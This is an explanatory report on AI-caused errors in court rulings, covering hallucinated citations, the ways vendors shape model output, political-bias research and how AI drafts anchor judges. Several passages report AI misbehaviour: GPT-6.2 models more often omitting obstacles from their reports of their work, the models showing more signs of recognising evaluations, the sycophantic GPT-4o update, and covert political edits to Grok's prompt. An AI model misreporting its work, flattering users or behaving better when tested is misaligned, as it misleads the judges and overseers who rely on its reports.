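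Two federal judges issued faulty orders that summer, and in both cases the AI was in their own chambers.

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, who said the company's directors and officers had misled them. On July 22, a lawyer for the company wrote to him about a "series of errors" in the opinion, including misattributed quotations and incorrect references to court decisions. The letter didn't mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion on July 23.

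Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order on July 20 against a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programs. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the statute and made claims the record did not support. It also relied on declarations from four people who had nothing to do with the case, MeriTalk reports. A citation check would have missed most of these errors, because they concerned the facts and the wording of the statute.

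Wingate also withdrew his order after lawyers questioned it. Mississippi's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, objected that he couldn't undo a ruling by deleting it and asked him to explain publicly what had gone wrong. She attached a copy to her filing, keeping the order on the public docket, according to The Washington Times (2025). Reuters reported in early August that Wingate would not explain.

#### What the judges told Senator Grassley

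Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on October 6. The public learned from their replies which tools the two chambers had used.

Neals called the release of the opinion "human error." A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, which violated the policies of the chambers and the law school. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesize public information on the docket. The clerk had not entered any sealed or confidential information.

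Neals described AI use in research and Wingate described AI use in drafting, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes both as AI drafting. The errors in Neals's chambers entered during research, which was the use of AI that the American judges in the Northwestern survey reported most often.

Both judges said the orders went onto the docket before the usual review, and both described steps to prevent a repeat, according to FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*. Their explanation is plausible, since an ordinary check against the record should have caught a declaration from someone unconnected to the case. But only the people in those chambers can confirm it, and a judge in this position would rather admit to a filing mistake than to signing an order he hadn't read properly.

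The letters also show that two common kinds of rule, bans and confidentiality requirements, can fail to prevent errors. Neals's chambers already prohibited what the intern did. Wingate said his clerk kept confidential data out of the tool, as most court policies require, but the order was still badly wrong.

Neals wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided irreparable harm. The opinion had been public for about three weeks before it was withdrawn. In late August he issued a corrected version and again refused to dismiss the suit, so the false material evidently wasn't necessary to the result. An outsider can't tell whether ChatGPT's research influenced the reasoning that remained.

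### False citations in orders that a party drafted

A judge can also sign an order containing AI errors when no one in chambers has used AI. If the winning side's lawyer drafts the order, a model's mistakes can pass from her brief into her draft and then into the ruling.

This apparently happened in a Georgia divorce. The husband obtained the divorce after notifying his wife only through a published notice. She later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

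On appeal, the wife pointed out the fake cases. The husband's lawyer did not respond to this argument and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to ask for attorney's fees.

The wife had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law, but this court held that the two nonexistent cases rebutted that presumption. It vacated the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum its rules allowed.

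Watkins made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the lawyer's brief. The case is therefore firm evidence that a judge signed an order containing invented law, but weaker evidence of AI's role. The opinion does not identify any AI product.

The cause is clearer in a second Georgia case. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial. On September 12, 2025, about ten weeks after the divorce ruling, a trial judge rejected her request in an order that a prosecutor had largely written. In *Payne v. State*, Land (2026) wrote for the Georgia Supreme Court that the order cited nonexistent cases and real cases that did not support its points. The prosecutor admitted using AI to draft the order and the state's briefs without checking the citations.

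The prosecution's draft ran to 37 pages and the final order to 33, according to Law & Crime, so the judge did not simply sign the first draft. False citations still remained in the final order. A judge can shorten and improve an AI draft without checking the authorities it cites, so signs of editing don't show that she verified it.

The justices questioned the prosecutor about the citations at a hearing in March 2026, six months after the order. In May they vacated the order and suspended her from practicing before them for six months. They told the trial court to write a new order without help from either side's lawyers, and urged other trial judges to remember that AI may have written the proposed orders they receive. More than seven months after the judge had rejected Payne's request for a new trial, the request still had no valid ruling.

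### Rulings overturned outside the United States

India's Supreme Court has dealt with two such cases in 2026. In one, a judge in the state of Andhra Pradesh cited four precedents invented by an AI tool when ruling on objections in a land dispute. In late February the Supreme Court said that basing a ruling on such citations was "misconduct" and not merely an error in decision-making, DW reports. This position puts much more of the responsibility on the judge than the handling of Neals's case did, where Neals called it human error and Grassley's inquiry ended with letters.

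The other case concerned the insolvency of Essel Infraprojects. In August 2024, a Mumbai tribunal let the insolvency proceed, citing several Supreme Court judgments. A lawyer for one of the company's suspended directors said only two of them could be verified. An appeals tribunal had upheld the ruling anyway. On July 2, 2026, the Supreme Court invalidated both decisions and sent the case back, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). OECD's *Indian Supreme Court Overturns Rulings Based on Fake AI-Generated Legal Precedents* (2026) adds that the court told the Bar Council, which regulates lawyers, to write guidelines.

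The invented precedents stood for 22 months and survived one appeal. They were presented as judgments of the country's highest court, so they should have been among the easiest to check. It is less certain that AI produced them, and in May Charlotin still marked the AI use as alleged.

A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award on April 22, 2026, because he had relied on four cases and one scholarly work that did not exist. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whose award binds the parties, usually with very limited rights of appeal. Charlotin lists the AI use as implied, meaning the court inferred it.

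In most of these cases, the losing side found the errors. CorMedix's lawyers, the wife in Georgia and the director's lawyer in Mumbai all had a reason to look up every citation. A tenant who loses an eviction case without a lawyer has the same reason but probably lacks the time, training or access to a legal database, so errors in her case are much less likely to reach Charlotin.

### How often legal research tools make mistakes

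The best-known measurements are old. Stanford researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 200,000 legal questions. The models hallucinated at least 75 percent of the time on questions about a court's main ruling, according to a law review article that Watkins quotes.

For a 2025 article, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products that search real documents before they answer. UNC Law Library reports that these products hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, and Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) says they came from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Search therefore reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. These rates don't measure what judges get from the same brands today, because the sellers have changed both the products and the models inside them.

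More recent tests are narrower. Ho and Martin's August 2026 comparison of Claude Fable 5 with a Westlaw feature, described earlier, did not produce a general error rate for either. A court that wants a current figure may have to run its own test.

Court decisions show that people still file false citations after using professional tools. For three decisions from late April 2026, Charlotin lists the tool as a LexisNexis product (seven invented cases), Lexis's Protégé (three) and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel (one). In *United States v. Farris*, also from April, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

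A few cases can't show how often these products fail. Some of the lawyers may also have blamed the wrong tool. Langham lists blaming the AI as a common excuse, and a lawyer may find it less embarrassing to name an expensive legal product than a free chatbot.

### Which companies' tools appear in the cases

Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the database's 587 American entries involving lawyers, so the database may not show whether one supplier's model caused most of the errors. About 57 of the 117 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 Claude, 6 Copilot, 5 Gemini and 3 Perplexity. Roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers, and some name more than one tool. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also reports that chatbots were the most common source of errors.

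ChatGPT's lead does not mean it hallucinates more than its competitors. It has more users than most of them, and people without a paid legal database have more reason to rely on it, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, found in an earlier set of 114 American cases that about 90 percent of the firms involved were solo practices or small firms, where lawyers often have no colleague or librarian to check a brief.

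The errors look much the same whichever company made the tool. ChatGPT, Perplexity and CoCounsel all appear in cases involving false material that someone failed to check. This is strong evidence of weak checking by lawyers and in some chambers, but it doesn't show that a company has pushed courts toward a particular view of the law, because an invented case usually supports whatever argument the user asked for.

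The database would also reveal little of that kind of influence, because Charlotin records only false material that a court has noticed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes AI mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Fake cases are the easiest to catch, since anyone can look them up. If the judge in the overtime example had signed the draft after the clerk's citation check, the order would have omitted a line of contrary rulings. But it would have contained no false statement for the worker's lawyer to report, so the case would not have entered the database.

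Even for ordinary hallucinations, the records are too thin to trace a fault to one model. If an update made a popular model start misquoting a particular statute, a court would need to know which filings and rulings had used that model, and which version. For most of the American lawyers' cases, nobody has recorded even the product's name. The letters to Grassley identified ChatGPT and Perplexity, but Perplexity offers models from several developers, so its name alone doesn't show whose model wrote the text that Wingate's clerk used.

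## How a vendor sets and changes what a model writes

Some decisions that shape a draft order date from months before the clerk requests it, and others may date from that morning. A company can change what a model writes at nine points, listed here roughly from earliest to latest. The speeds given are estimates.

| Point of control | Who can change it | How fast | Would a court notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
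| Training data | Developer | Months, with a new model | Hardly ever |
| Post-training | Developer, or a seller that trains the model further | Days to weeks | Only by repeating old questions and comparing the answers |
| Published behavior document | Developer | A day for the text, longer for the model | Yes, if someone reads the new version |
| System prompt | Developer, seller, sometimes the court | Minutes | Only if the prompt is public or the answers turn strange |
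| Refusals and filters | Developer and seller | Minutes for a filter, weeks for a trained refusal | A refusal is obvious, but a softened answer isn't |
| Choice and ranking of sources | Whoever runs the search, usually the seller | Minutes to days | Only by running the same search elsewhere |
| Routing between models | Developer or seller | Minutes | Rarely, unless the product displays the model's name |
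| Updates | Developer | Days | If the company announces them or the court retests |
| Retirement of old versions | Developer | Often after months of notice, sometimes less | Yes |

Some changes to what a model writes are accidents, and others are design choices that the company announces. A government can also press for changes, for example through the terms on which it buys software. In covert steering, a company, or someone inside it, alters a model to move users toward a conclusion and hides this from them. Any of these could produce the same sentence in a draft order, so a judge can't tell from the text which one caused it.

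### Training data and post-training

A developer chooses the text for pre-training and can seldom change that choice until it trains a new model. The choice can affect legal work even if the developer has no political aim. For instance, trial judges leave many routine orders unpublished, so a model trained mostly on published opinions had fewer examples of how judges rule on ordinary motions.

Training on partisan text can also shift the politics of a model's output. Feng and colleagues (2023, cited in *PoliticsBench*, 2026) continued pre-training small, older models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and forum posts. The models' scores on a political test tended to move in the same direction as the text, though usually not far.

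Post-training is quicker and more direct. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's answers at this stage by combining many signals, including whether the answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The choice and weight of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

If the people who rate draft memos prefer the ones that reach a firm conclusion, training would make the model more decisive on every open legal question, including those on which trial judges disagree. This would happen without anyone at the company making a decision about law.

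A political slant can arise the same way. Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, the programs that supply the scores, to prefer true statements to false ones. The reward models then tended to rate left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. The experiment did not test finished chatbots, but it shows how a developer could introduce a slant while pursuing a widely shared goal such as truthfulness.

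### What the published behavior documents commit a company to

Two developers publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. These documents make design choices public, and they are the easiest of a vendor's means of control for a court to examine.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets up a chain of command. As *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains, the model follows the Spec itself and then instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on the model, and from users. A legal software company counts as a developer, so its system prompt can override some of the default behavior a court may have read about.

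The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models not to steer users toward an agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. That rule would cover the overtime case, where the draft left out one of two lines of rulings, if the model had caused the omission. The Spec's stated goals also include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. That is a normal aim for a company, but a model that avoids embarrassing its developer may be more cautious about a case than the judge wants.

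OpenAI says that the public version of its Model Spec may not include every detail and that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. A court can therefore learn OpenAI's aims from the Spec, but it has to test the model to find out how the model behaves.

OpenAI can also rewrite the Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of an earlier version that once the chain of command contains all the other rules, whoever is at the top can change them. A court has no vote on a revision, but it can compare the old text with the new.

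Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude’s new constitution* that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the model's training, and the company released the full text on January 21, 2026. For some weeks, then, anyone drafting with Opus 4.5 was using a model trained on principles that Anthropic had not yet published.

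Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also doesn't fully fit some of the company's models for specialized uses. A court that buys a specialized legal model should ask whether the constitution applies to it, since it may not, even if the model is called Claude.

A change in a company's public statements can also wrongly suggest that its models changed. In January 2025, OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from its proposals for US AI policy. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) reports that a spokesperson called this streamlining and pointed to the Model Spec, which still included guidance to be objective. The phrase was in a policy paper, so its removal is not evidence that any model changed.

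### The edits to Grok's system prompt

The clearest documented case of someone inside a vendor changing a model's political answers involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A few of the federal judges in the Northwestern survey had used Grok in their work.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change, which it said an employee had made without approval.

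A second edit followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, and Grok began telling people who had asked about something else about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, directing it "to provide a specific response on a political topic." xAI did not name the person.

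xAI admitted that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes in this incident, and it promised more checks on its employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also posted Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

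If xAI's account is right, neither edit was company policy. But both look deliberate, since somebody wrote an instruction with political content and users weren't told. The May edit comes close to covert steering, but it was aimed at the public on a social network. The altered prompt may never have applied to a judge using Grok through another app.

The public noticed the May edit within hours because Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about other subjects. An instruction that affected only questions about one statute would produce answers on the right subject, in the usual tone, and a clerk would have little reason to suspect it. Publishing the prompts helps people find such an instruction, provided the published text is the text in use. It helps less with a legal product, because the seller adds its own prompt and search.

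### Filters, search rankings and routing

A court is most likely to run into a refusal in criminal cases, where a model may decline to summarize testimony about a bomb or the abuse of a child. That is a nuisance, but the clerk who asked for the summary knows to read the transcript herself. A summary that leaves out the most graphic details is more dangerous, because those details may determine how serious the offense was, and the clerk may not know they are missing.

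Developers change what their models refuse for reasons unrelated to courts. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, after it found that they had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, according to the safety summary discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The adjustment concerned high-risk requests in general, which may be more common in a criminal court's work than in most offices.

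The choice of sources is probably the strongest control a seller of legal AI has, because the model builds its answer from whatever the search returns. Changing the search ranking to favor decisions that other courts cite often is a reasonable way to find important cases, but in the overtime dispute it could push the newer or less popular line of rulings out of the dozen cases that reach the model. The February edit to Grok also restricted its sources, and a reader could not have known from any single answer what Grok had been told to ignore. A court that pays for a second database can check a ranking by running the same search there.

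Routing means sending each request to one of several models, usually to save money or time. CoCounsel and Learned Hand both combine models from several developers, so two clerks with similar questions may get answers from different companies' models. ChatGPT has also routed requests between OpenAI's own models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the automatic switch had failed for part of a day and made the new model seem much less capable than it was. The failure was unintended, but a clerk using ChatGPT that day would have received weaker research under the same product name.

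### Updates: the GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 cases

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A clerk who opened ChatGPT on Friday, Monday and Wednesday could have used three different configurations without changing any settings.

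OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Its standard test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance.

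The sycophancy in OpenAI's model was accidental and is well documented. It matters to courts because it would be much harder to see in legal work than flattery is in a chat. A clerk who writes "I think the complaint is too vague, draft the analysis" would get an analysis that makes a stronger case for dismissal than the law supports. OpenAI did not report any effect on legal work, so this is an inference from how the model treated users in general.

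In November 2026, OpenAI reported a different kind of regression before outsiders found it. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, where they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

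A court might ask a model to check forty citations when three of the cases won't open. A good report would name those three. If the model instead listed all forty as checked, the clerk would be less careful than if she had used no AI. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce such omissions. A company that builds a legal product on the same model would probably have to write and test its own instructions.

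OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as a result. A court that tests a product on old motions before buying it could be misled in the same way, because a model that recognizes the test may behave better during it than afterward.

Model updates now come every few weeks. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes changes OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 after its release, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October 7 update to two more models. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, two months after OpenAI launched its legal platform with GPT-6 Astra. A court system that spends a year on procurement will have tested a model several versions older than the one its judges get, unless the contract fixes the version.

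Developers also retire old models. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Retirement can also destroy evidence. If a litigant asks in 2028 whether a model's slant affected a 2026 ruling, the court may be unable to rerun the clerk's request on the same model.

### How much political slant researchers have measured

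Most studies that test chatbots with political questionnaires find that they lean left. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews several of them. One compared AI-written text with the language of members of Congress and found it closer to that of Democrats. That result is relevant to bill drafting, although similar vocabulary doesn't prove that a model would write a different law.

In the largest of the reviewed studies, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived a leftward slant in most of the models. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant. One line in a system prompt can therefore change how partisan a model seems, in either direction. The study measured perception, and a reader may see slant in an accurate answer that she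 dislikes.

A more basic problem with questionnaires is that models often give a different answer if a researcher rewords a statement or lets them answer freely. Many studies use the Political Compass Test, which asks whether one agrees with a series of statements and places the result on a left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) sets out to measure how far the scores move with language, wording and assigned persona. One of its hypotheses is that a small model's score near the center may mean only that the model barely responds to the content of the statements, not that it holds moderate views.

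A model may also adapt its answers to whoever seems to be asking. According to the title of a 2026 paper cited in both *Poli-Bias* (2026) and *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), political bias audits "capture sycophancy to the inferred auditor." If so, a questionnaire partly measures the model's guess about what the researcher wants. In a court, two judges with opposite views could each get a memo that agrees with them, which would be a different danger from a fixed slant.

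Newer tests are designed to be closer to real use. *PoliticsBench* uses role-play over several turns, and *Whose Side Are You On?* uses politicians' social media posts. None of these tests has a model draft a bench memo or an amendment. A model that leans left on gun control in a questionnaire might still apply a pleading standard evenly, and a central score does not guarantee that a model will.

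#### What companies do about it

OpenAI published its own test, *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, in October 2025. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked the answers for five faults, including personal opinions, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than earlier ones, and that bias was still more likely when the question was emotionally charged.

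The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That figure counts all responses, and most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so the rate in a legislative office would presumably be higher. OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and reported the score, so a court would want someone else to repeat the test.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a way to score slant that could be used with any model. A grader reads one strongly left-wing text and one strongly right-wing text on the same subject. It then places the model's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means balanced. The method avoids the artificial questionnaire, but the scale's midpoint depends on which two texts someone picked for its ends.

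### US federal rules on "unbiased" AI

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," requires language models sold to federal agencies to be truthful, accurate and ideologically neutral. The neutrality requirement rules out partisan judgments that the developer has deliberately built in.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), set out how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures so that contracts for language models would include terms on the principles, according to ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026) passed the requirements on to the department's contracting officers on May 8.

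At a minimum, an agency must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, model documentation, user materials and a way for users to give feedback. It may also ask about pre-training, post-training, evaluations and changes made by third parties. Government Executive (2025) reports that agencies should not force a vendor to hand over the model's weights. OMB also expects that a reseller will usually know less about the model than its original developer, a problem for a court that buys a product built on someone else's model.

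Lawfare, a legal and policy analysis site, criticizes the memo as too weak to achieve its aim because vendors can evaluate themselves and have leeway over what information they provide, and because it mostly doesn't cover existing contracts. An opposite objection is that people disagree about what "neutral" means, and a vendor that wants federal business has a reason to adopt the current administration's understanding of it. A later administration could use the same contract terms to push vendors the other way.

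The requirements do not apply to courts or Congress. OMB applies them to each "agency," meaning an executive department, a military department or an independent establishment. The statutory clause it cites for the last term covers establishments in the executive branch. The memo omits the next clause, which would have added the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

The order and the memo could still affect courts indirectly. A developer may find it cheaper to train one model for all customers than to keep a separate version for federal agencies. Judges would then read text from a model adjusted to satisfy the executive branch, which is a party to many federal cases. The order and the memo are firm evidence of government pressure on vendors, but not that any developer has retrained a model because of it or that such a change has affected a ruling.

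### "Present both sides" and a settled point of law

Neutrality rules can distort legal work even when everyone means well. Suppose a vendor worried about complaints of slant adds a sentence to its system prompt telling the model to present both sides of every dispute. In the overtime case, that instruction might have helped by bringing the missing rulings into the draft.

Suppose the judge dismissed the case and the worker wants to appeal. She received the order promptly but filed her notice of appeal 75 days later and never asked for an extension. Federal law gives her 30 days to appeal and another 30 days after that deadline to request an extension. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that judges have no power to excuse a missed deadline of this kind, however sympathetic the reason. It also rejected its older decisions allowing exceptions.

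A lawyer on the appeals court's staff asks the product for a memo on whether the appeal can go ahead. Following its instruction, the model writes that some courts enforce the deadline strictly while others have excused late appeals in the interest of fairness. It cites *Bowles* for strict enforcement, and the older decisions and the four *Bowles* dissenters for excusing late appeals.

Every case in the memo exists and every quotation is accurate, so a hallucination check finds nothing. The memo is still wrong, because it presents a settled question as open. Legal databases flag decisions that a higher court has overruled, so the lawyer has a good chance of spotting the older cases. If she doesn't, the employer may have to keep fighting an appeal that the court has no power to hear. The five-point political scale wouldn't catch the error either, because an answer halfway between "too late"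 and "on time" would score as balanced.

Anthropic tells Claude to avoid false balance and to be reticent only on questions where informed people reasonably disagree. OpenAI asks its models to give more attention to the positions with the best factual support. But a seller's blunt instruction may conflict with these defaults, and the lawyer using the model can't see that instruction.

A better instruction would ask for the binding rule first, then whether a higher court has settled the point, and then for contrary authority. The model would still have to judge what is settled, and it could make the opposite mistake, as the draft in the overtime case did. A court that writes the instruction itself at least knows which mistake it is risking.

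### Whether a vendor has covertly steered a court or legislature

None of the incidents described so far is a documented case of a vendor covertly steering a court or a legislature. The GPT-4o update was an accident. OpenAI itself disclosed the omissions in GPT-6.2. The Grok edits were hidden and political, but they reached the general public, and xAI attributes them to individuals who broke its rules.

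The lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because drafts and prompts usually stay private and a narrow change to a search ranking would leave no false citation to report. Proof would probably have to come from an employee, a leaked prompt or stored logs.

There are also good reasons to doubt that a large vendor would try. The same model serves lawyers on both sides of most disputes, many employees can see changes to it, and the company could lose its whole legal business if it were exposed. These reasons are weaker for one employee acting alone, which xAI says happened twice in four months.

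## How an AI draft influences the person who signs it

A slant or gap in a model's draft affects a ruling only if it gets past the judge who signs. Some judges will miss it because they are careless or rushed, but a draft can also influence a judge who reads carefully.

### How a draft can move a decision

Suppose a tenant loses an eviction case because she was in the hospital and missed the hearing, and she asks the judge to reopen it. A clerk uploads the file to an AI product and asks for a proposed order.

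The model has to choose which facts to mention. Its draft covers how the landlord posted the notice and how much rent the tenant owes, but leaves out a hospital record on page 212 of the file. The draft then frames the question as whether the tenant received proper notice. A judge who started from the file might have asked whether she had a good excuse for missing the hearing. Finally, the draft recommends denying the tenant's request, which looks like the obvious answer given the facts and the question it presents.

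Rejecting a draft also takes more work than signing it. The judge can sign the denial in a minute. To grant the request, she has to find the hospital record, check the rule on excuses and write new reasons, or at least give the model new instructions. On a day with forty motions, the extra half hour this takes makes her more likely to sign the denial, which favors the landlord.

Nobody in this example tried to steer the judge, and a human clerk's memo could have had the same faults. A commentary published by Thomson Reuters calls choices like these "micro-judgments" and warns that poorly designed AI could bury them deeper in a ruling. A draft bill can influence legislators in the same way. In the home insulation example, a draft that offers a tax credit encourages them to discuss the size of the credit rather than whether a grant would work better.

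### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or answer to pull later judgments toward it, even when people have good reason to ignore it. Suppose a draft order awards a lawyer $40,000 in fees. The judge checks it, finds errors and cuts the award to $34,000. If she had started from the lawyer's time sheets, she might have reached $25,000.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the task requires. A judge shows it when she signs the $40,000 order unread because the software is usually right. More careful checking would help her, but it would help less against anchoring, because the judge who arrived at $34,000 did check. Anchoring can also happen without a machine, since a party's demand can have the same effect.

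Researchers found anchoring in judges long before chatbots. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, lists several such experiments. In one from 2006, Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice to set a prosecutor's sentencing demand in a shoplifting case. Those who rolled a nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, and those who rolled a three gave about five.

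In another experiment, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 federal magistrate judges how much they would award a badly injured plaintiff. Some first had to rule on a weak motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000. Those judges awarded about $880,000 on average, while the others awarded about $1.25 million.

The motion is closer to an AI draft than the dice are, because the judges read its argument as part of a case. But in both experiments the judges had to choose a number, and there was no single right answer. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a draft's proposed sentence or award could shift a judge's decision toward it, but weaker evidence that a draft could sway her on a legal conclusion, which she can check against precedent.

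In an older study of bail recommendations in actual use, judges said they weighed many factors, including criminal history, employment and local ties, but they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary. Like a draft, a recommendation gives the judge a first answer. However, the prosecutors may also have been responding to the same facts as the judges, so their agreement doesn't prove that the recommendations influenced the judges.

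Tom Martin argues in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment* (2026) that an AI draft is unusually easy to anchor on because it resembles a lawyer's own work. This is plausible, but the experiments on judges described above didn't test it.

### Experiments on writing with a slanted AI

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media was either good or bad.

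People who saw the suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the model's side. The slant also affected what they said they believed. In a survey afterward, 45 percent of those with the favorable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, which researchers usually call a small effect. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.)

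Copying doesn't explain the whole result. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5 percent whole from the model. Only 10 percent of those who agreed with the model's position said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. If judges react the same way, a judge who already leans toward the landlord is the least likely to notice that a draft does too.

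A larger study, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, appeared in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those who saw slanted AI suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

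Williams-Ceci's team also tried warning people about the bias, before and after they wrote. "Nothing helped," her co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). Even people who used none of the suggested text moved toward the AI's position.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a similar problem in shopping. When a chatbot promoted sponsored books, 61 percent of people picked one, against a baseline of about 20 percent. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship afterward, the share of people who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. An "AI can make mistakes" notice on a court's drafting tool is therefore unlikely to remove much of the tool's influence.

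*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on 1,291 sessions with a slanted writing tool and interviews with 19 writers who watched replays of their sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then spent their effort evaluating the suggestion instead of thinking of their own ideas. Topics raised in suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for copied text. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the result. Judges can also edit a draft, so feeling in control is poor evidence that the draft hasn't influenced them.

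#### When slanted AI had almost no effect

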